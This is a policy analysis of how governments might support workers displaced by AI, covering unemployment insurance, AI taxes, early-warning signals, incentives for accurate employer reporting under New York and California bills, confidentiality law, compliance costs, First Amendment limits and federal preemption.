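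The pandemic is the strongest argument for repairing the general unemployment insurance system before a crisis. NELP's *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026), from a group that campaigns for workers' rights, reports that new benefit claims rose from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million in spring 2020, compared with a previous record of 695,000. By then it was too late for major reforms. The system may also be missing ordinary job losses now. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that claims in 2026 have not risen with unemployment, which researchers attribute partly to differences between states' rules.

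Congress could also make AI companies pay for help for workers, without anyone having to prove which layoffs AI caused. Wyden has proposed a tax on data centres to fund support for workers. *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026) collects endorsements of a bill that would make the industry pay for training and a stronger safety net. Another bill would tax AI tokens, the small units of text that AI systems process. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) explains that the money would pay for work in construction, child care and elder care if AI caused mass unemployment. A tax on AI might raise too little or too much for the number of people displaced.

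The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, has suggested a practical way to decide who should receive the more expensive help. It would extend TAA to job losses from technology and from major changes in government policy. For automation, officials would consult a list of affected occupations and information about the particular layoff. If claims handling were on the list, a claims handler would need to show little more than a job title and a layoff.

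A list of occupations eligible for extra help would cover some people whose layoffs had nothing to do with AI. Including them is reasonable, because they would be looking for work in the same shrinking occupation. Officials could update the list from wage records if employers added occupation codes. The best combination would be better unemployment benefits for everyone, plus long training courses and wage insurance for people leaving listed occupations. Investigators could then concentrate on unusual cases, such as a supplier whose main customer replaced it with AI.

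### Acting on warnings that are usually wrong

A list of occupations can determine who gets help after a layoff, but an early warning is meant to prompt action beforehand. Most such warnings may be false alarms, even if the signal is quite accurate.

Suppose a state has 10,000 firms and 2 per cent of them will cut jobs because of AI in the next year. Officials use a signal, such as a deployment report followed by a drop in hiring, that correctly flags 80 per cent of those firms and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others.

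| | Will shed jobs | Will not shed jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 flagged firms will shed jobs, so about one flag in four is correct. False alarms outnumber correct flags because 5 per cent of the 9,800 firms that won't shed jobs is much more than 80 per cent of the 200 that will.

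If officials help workers at all 650 firms, they pay for about four workers for every one who will be at risk. The help is therefore worthwhile only if its value to each worker at risk is at least four times its cost per worker.

A visit from a job adviser easily passes this test. If a visit costs $2,000 and each firm has 20 staff doing the affected work, the state spends $100 per worker. The visit needs to save each worker at risk only about $400, which is less than a week's pay for most full-time employees. Visiting all 650 firms would cost $1.3 million.

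A year of training and income support at TAA's median rates costs $22,500 per worker. Offering it to the affected staff at all 650 firms would cost up to $292.5 million, and about $220 million of that would go to people at firms that were not going to cut jobs. To justify the total cost, the support would therefore have to be worth about $91,000 to each worker at risk. Hyman estimated the gain in earnings at only $50,000 over ten years.

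Officials can avoid most of this waste by approving workers for help early but paying only those who lose their jobs. TAA worked this way, because its approvals covered layoffs for the next two years. If an alarm proved false, the state would pay for an investigation but not for benefits. The main danger is that a company might lay off more people once it knew they would receive support, which Hyman identifies as a possible problem with TAA.

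| Response | Evidence officials should have first |
|---|---|
| Adviser's visit, or a request for more recent staffing figures | A flag |
| Skills assessments and short evening courses for current staff | A flag, and confirmation from the firm or its workers that tasks are changing |
| Approval for benefits that begin only after a layoff | An investigator's finding, or an occupation on the official list |
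| Income support and full-time training | An actual job loss and approval for benefits |
| A new two-year college course | Several quarters of falling employment in the old occupation and evidence of jobs in the new one |

Confirmation should be quick, because a worker may have only a few months before losing the job. GovAI warns that governments can misallocate money if they overreact to AI and leave workers without support if they prepare too little. The signal in this example also misses 40 firms that will cut jobs, so their workers would depend on the general unemployment system.

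Officials would need to recalculate the signal's accuracy as AI spread. If 10 per cent of firms were going to cut jobs instead of 2 per cent, the same signal would flag 800 of those firms and 450 that were not. Nearly two in three warnings would then be correct, and the state could justify spending much more on each one.

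## Cost, confidentiality and the incentive to report honestly

An insurer that has replaced twenty claims handlers with software has a reason to report zero on the state's form. If it reports twenty, it may have to answer questions from journalists, its union and its own lawyers. The state can encourage honesty by punishing false reports or by making honest ones less damaging, but New York's bill does little of either.

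### When the truth is the cheaper answer

If managers care only about money, they will report truthfully when:

p × F > C

Here *p* is the chance that the state detects a false report, *F* is the penalty the firm would pay, and *C* is the legal and reputational cost of admitting that AI was the cause. Suppose the admission would cost the insurer $100,000. To deter a false report, the penalty must exceed $1 million if the state catches one false report in ten, but only $125,000 if it catches eight in ten.

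Many managers would tell the truth even if the penalty were smaller, because they dislike lying or fear a leak. But *C* is probably larger for a company that has displaced 2,000 people than for one that has displaced two, so the biggest job losses are the most likely to go unreported. For some companies *C* is negative, because investors like to hear that AI has cut costs. Those companies will exaggerate unless the penalty also covers exaggeration.

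### What New York's fine punishes

Under the New York State Senate bill, a covered business that "fails to report" would owe up to $500 a day. That is enough to make most firms file, because the state can easily see that a form is missing and the fines could soon exceed the cost of filing. If the return takes forty hours of staff time at $75 an hour, it would cost $3,000, the same as six days of fines at the maximum rate.

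The correction period weakens even this incentive. The commissioner must waive or reduce the fine if a business corrects the violation within 90 days of being notified by the state. A firm could ignore the deadline, wait for the notice, file two months later and perhaps pay nothing. It would owe $182,500 only if it stayed in violation for a year and was fined at the maximum rate.

The fine does not deter false estimates. A firm that files "0" on 1 March has reported, and the bill contains no penalty for a wrong number, no audit and no duty to keep records. The fine for a false estimate, *F*, is therefore zero, and so is the expected fine, *p* × *F*, however many false reports the state catches. The state could argue that a knowingly false return is not a proper report, but the firm would still have 90 days to correct it. Even if the state could collect a full year's fines, it would have to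 catch more than 55 per cent of false reports before honest reporting became the cheaper choice for the insurer facing a $100,000 cost.

New York's criminal law also makes it a misdemeanour to knowingly file a false document with a public office. A prosecutor would have to prove that managers knew the figure was false, which is hard when they are estimating what would have happened without AI. Federal law on compulsory business censuses sets better incentives, because a company can be fined up to $10,000 for a wilfully false answer but only up to $500 for refusing to answer.

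### Questions with checkable answers

A factual question changes both sides of the inequality. If the form asks how many people the insurer employed on 31 December, the state can check the answer against the wage records it already holds. The insurer also doesn't have to mention AI, so the answer is less embarrassing. Suppose computer matching catches nine in ten false totals, and an honest answer costs the insurer $10,000 in unwelcome attention. A penalty of a little over $11,000 would then be enough to make honesty cheaper, on average, than lying.

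Payroll records can verify only part of a company's report. Without occupation codes, they would show no change in headcount at an insurer that replaced twenty claims handlers with twenty sales agents, so auditors would have to examine job titles at a sample of firms. Auditors could check the date the software came into use against its logs and the supplier's invoices, but they couldn't determine from any record how many handlers the insurer would have employed without the software.

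An early version of California's SB 951, described in the Legislature's June analysis, would have let anyone report an employer that had failed to give notice of AI layoffs, provided they had documents such as a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filing or an executive's public statement. A company that told investors AI was cutting its workforce but did not notify the state would have risked a complaint. The signed law has no such provision, although California's labour commissioner can still examine an employer's books when investigating a layoff notice.

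Employees often know more than outsiders about how their company uses AI. According to Fisher Phillips, the draft Great American AI Act would protect workers who report violations of federal law involving AI, and anyone whose employer punished them for reporting would get reinstatement and double back pay. A claims handler who had trained their employer's AI software could then more safely challenge a layoff notice that failed to mention it.

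The draft's protection for good-faith estimates makes some sense, since honest managers will often be wrong. The early California version set a better condition because it would have excluded employers that never investigated. A court could reduce the penalty if the employer had conducted a reasonable investigation and had reasonable grounds for believing it had complied.

### Confidential surveys, public filings and audits

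The three main ways to encourage honesty give information to different people.

| Method | Effect on the firm's choice | Who learns about a particular firm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential statistical survey | Greatly lowers the cost of admitting AI's role | Only the statistical agency | Officials cannot use the answer to help that firm's workers |
| Public filing under penalty | Raises the penalty, but also the cost of admission | Everyone | Firms have more reason to write "0" |
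| Audit against payroll records | Raises the chance of detection | Officials, and others if the law allows | Cannot establish the cause |

The contrast between the New York Fed's survey and the state's empty checkboxes is some evidence that confidentiality encourages honest reporting, although the two covered different firms.

Federal law makes a promise of confidentiality credible. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002 covers answers that an agency collects under a pledge of confidentiality for purely statistical purposes. Unless the firm consents, the agency may not use those answers in identifiable form for regulation or law enforcement, or release them under a freedom-of-information request. An official who wilfully discloses them faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

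Congress had to strengthen the older law that protects the Census Bureau's surveys. In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Trade Commission could demand the copies of census forms that a company had kept. Congress extended the law's protection to those copies the following year.

The same protection keeps useful information from towns and workers. In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the Supreme Court refused to let local governments see the Census Bureau's address lists, which the governments wanted so they could challenge what they believed was an undercount of their residents. Similarly, a labour department that promised statistical confidentiality could not use an insurer's answer to decide where to send a job adviser.

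The published figures would provide the least information about small places. If a county has two insurers and the state reports that they cut 46 claims handlers between them, the one that cut 30 can work out that its rival cut 16. Agencies usually withhold figures that would reveal one company's data in this way, so a town that depends on one large employer may get no local figure, even though job losses there could harm it most.

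New York's bill handles this trade-off badly. It has no confidentiality clause, and the federal statistical law does not cover returns that a state collects for itself. The state's report would contain aggregate data, but a journalist could request an individual insurer's return under New York's Freedom of Information Law. To prevent its release, the insurer would have to argue that disclosure would expose a trade secret or seriously harm its competitive position. Companies would therefore have reason to fear publicity, even though their workers would have no right to see the return.

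Under a better rule, an employer would tell its own staff which tasks the software was taking over and when. It would give the labour department the same facts, plus the supplier's name and the employer's plans for the next year, and the department would publish only totals. The rule would need to let officials use the individual reports for job advice and benefits. Federal rules already treat unemployment insurance records in roughly this way, requiring states to keep them confidential but letting public officials use them for their duties.

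### What business groups object to and how unions reply

The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored SB 951, declared victory when Newsom signed it. By then legislators had removed much of what business groups disliked, but Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the law because of compliance costs and potential penalties. The Chamber's objections overlap with those of the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Business Council of New York State.

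A company with 51 staff has no department to study how AI affects its workforce, and it can't be sure the form will stay short. The Business Council of New York State calls the labour department's power to add questions a "blank check". The California Senate's spring analysis reports a similar complaint about paperwork from landscape contractors and small school districts. The unions replied that employers could combine the new notice with the ordinary layoff notice, and legislators eventually merged the two. That wouldn't reduce the burden in New York, where the annual return would be a new form. But the power to add questions could make the return easier to complete if the department used it to ask for payroll figures that firms already have.

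The Business Council argues that New York would punish companies for failing to report numbers that nobody can attribute to AI. Attribution is difficult, but the fine is for not filing. Firms therefore have little to fear from filing a wrong estimate, whether the error is honest or deliberate. The unions told California legislators that the reports would be one source among several, alongside research and data from AI developers, and that the alternative was "speculation and media reports". This is a fair defence of imperfect data, but a weaker one when the errors run in a predictable direction, because combining an undercount with better sources helps only if analysts know roughly how large the undercount is.

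*Trade secrets.* The chamber's coalition objected that California would make companies publish the AI system they used, its supplier, the jobs it automated and their reasons for buying it. The coalition noted that an employer that blames a weak economy for a layoff doesn't have to publish its financial projections. Legislators dropped the requirements to name the supplier and give reasons. The remaining details are less sensitive, because a competitor gains little from learning that an insurer uses document-processing software for routine claims. It would gain much more from learning that the insurer plans to automate two-fifths of its claims within a year, which is a good reason to keep forecasts confidential.

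*Duplicate rules.* The chamber's coalition wanted California's legislators to wait for the governor's review of the layoff-notice law. In New York, Senator George Borrello said the labour department could survey employers instead, according to the Post-Journal. In the New York State Senate press release, the bill's sponsors and unions say they want a recurring dataset covering industries and regions. A well-designed survey could supply that at lower cost, unless the firms with the most to report declined to answer. New York could avoid this by making the survey compulsory for the firms it selected.

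The Silicon Valley Leadership Group's best point is that employers that attribute layoffs to AI face duties that other employers don't. In comments to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it called this an "asymmetric and disproportionate compliance burden". Two insurers might each lay off 60 claims handlers after buying the same software. If only one admits the software's role, it must put "technology displacement" at the top of its notice and describe the automated work, while the other can call the layoffs "restructuring" and file an ordinary notice.

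The unions argue that automation warrants a special notice because it may leave workers unemployed for longer. That is a good reason to collect the information, but employers would still benefit from not mentioning automation. California could remove that benefit by asking every employer that gives notice whether it had introduced new software for the affected tasks in the past year. Both insurers would then have to give the same answer, which could be checked, whatever reason they gave for the layoffs.

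### What the rules would cost

California's Employment Development Department expected to spend $1.8 million at first and at least $400,000 a year after that on an early version of SB 951. The Department of Industrial Relations expected to spend more than $300,000 a year on enforcement. Together, these estimates come to about $4.9 million over five years, or roughly five cents a year for each worker in the state. The Employment Development Department also warned that the computer changes might not be ready by 1 January 2027, according to the California Legislature's May analysis. The signed law should cost less because it left out the hiring notice, but it provides no money.

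The enforcement budget would have paid for perhaps two or three people. They could have followed up complaints but not audited thousands of employers, so the chance of detection would have stayed low. Automatically matching reports with wage records would be a cheaper way to raise that chance.

Reliable estimates of employers' costs are harder to find. The California Chamber of Commerce put SB 951 on a list of 26 proposals it considered damaging, and argued that the AI bills among them would worsen the state's affordability crisis (CalChamber, 2026). Its best-known dollar figure is for a different bill, SB 7, which it estimated would cost between $524 million and more than $1 billion a year (CalChamber, 2025). Most of that cost would have come from hiring more human resources staff to handle workers' requests for data and appeals against automated decisions. Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October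 2025. SB 951 creates no such requests or appeals, so the SB 7 estimate is almost no help in judging what a layoff notice would cost.

As a rough estimate, New York's return would cost $60 million a year if 20,000 firms each spent $3,000 on it. For a company with 51 staff, $3,000 is about $59 per worker. A company with 5,000 staff that spent five times as much would pay $3 per worker. These figures assume that a small firm spends forty hours on the return, which could be far too low if lawyers reviewed every estimate or far too high if most firms wrote "0". A return built from payroll records would cost less after the first year, because payroll software could fill in most of it.

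### When the government can make companies speak

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it. Courts give the government more leeway when it requires businesses to disclose plain facts. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) concerned an Ohio lawyer who had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court ruled that a state could require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a service if the rule had a reasonable purpose and was not unduly burdensome.

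*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) narrowed that principle. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Supreme Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice was about the state's services and because abortion is a controversial subject.

Later cases point in different directions for AI reports:

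- In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), a federal appeals court rejected a rule that made companies say publicly that their products had not been found "conflict free". The court objected that this forced them to accept moral blame for a war in central Africa.
- In *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023), another appeals court found no First Amendment problem with making companies explain why they bought back their own shares, although it rejected the rule on other grounds.
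- In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the appeals court that covers California blocked a requirement for social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because the reports would reveal their opinions on controversial subjects.

A state could probably require an insurer to report how many claims handlers it has and when it began using its software, because both are facts about its own business. A requirement to state that AI caused 60 layoffs would be easier to challenge, because the statement is partly a judgement and the subject is politically charged. The buyback case supports the state, since it also involved a company's reasons. Employers' best argument against California's compulsory heading comes from the conflict-minerals case, though they must use the heading only if AI was a substantial cause.

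Reports that only the government sees are easier to defend. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an appeals court let the SEC require an investment manager to disclose its holdings to the agency, and declined to decide whether publishing them would be lawful. Campbell reports that Hochul, who recently vetoed a different AI bill, worried that its compulsory accuracy warnings would apply even to artistic or expressive content. Her veto is a poor guide to the staffing return, which would require no message to the public.

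### Whether Washington could override the states

The Business Council calls federal preemption (federal law overriding state law) "imminent". Congress had not passed a general override of state AI laws by early December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill.

For three years, the draft Great American AI Act would override only those state laws that regulate how companies build AI models. Fisher Phillips notes that state rules on how employers use AI, including Connecticut's new law, would remain. The draft would add a federal question about AI to layoff notices without removing the states' questions. The firm's lobbyists expected the draft to make little progress before August, and thought it might gain support in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

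President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws, including any that might force companies using AI to report information in violation of the First Amendment. That could include New York's return. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so employers would still have to comply unless a court blocked the law or Congress overrode it.

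States could reduce this risk by asking every employer for staff numbers by occupation without mentioning AI. A court or a later Congress would be much less likely to treat the collection of ordinary labour statistics as AI regulation. A broader federal override could still block questions about the software itself.
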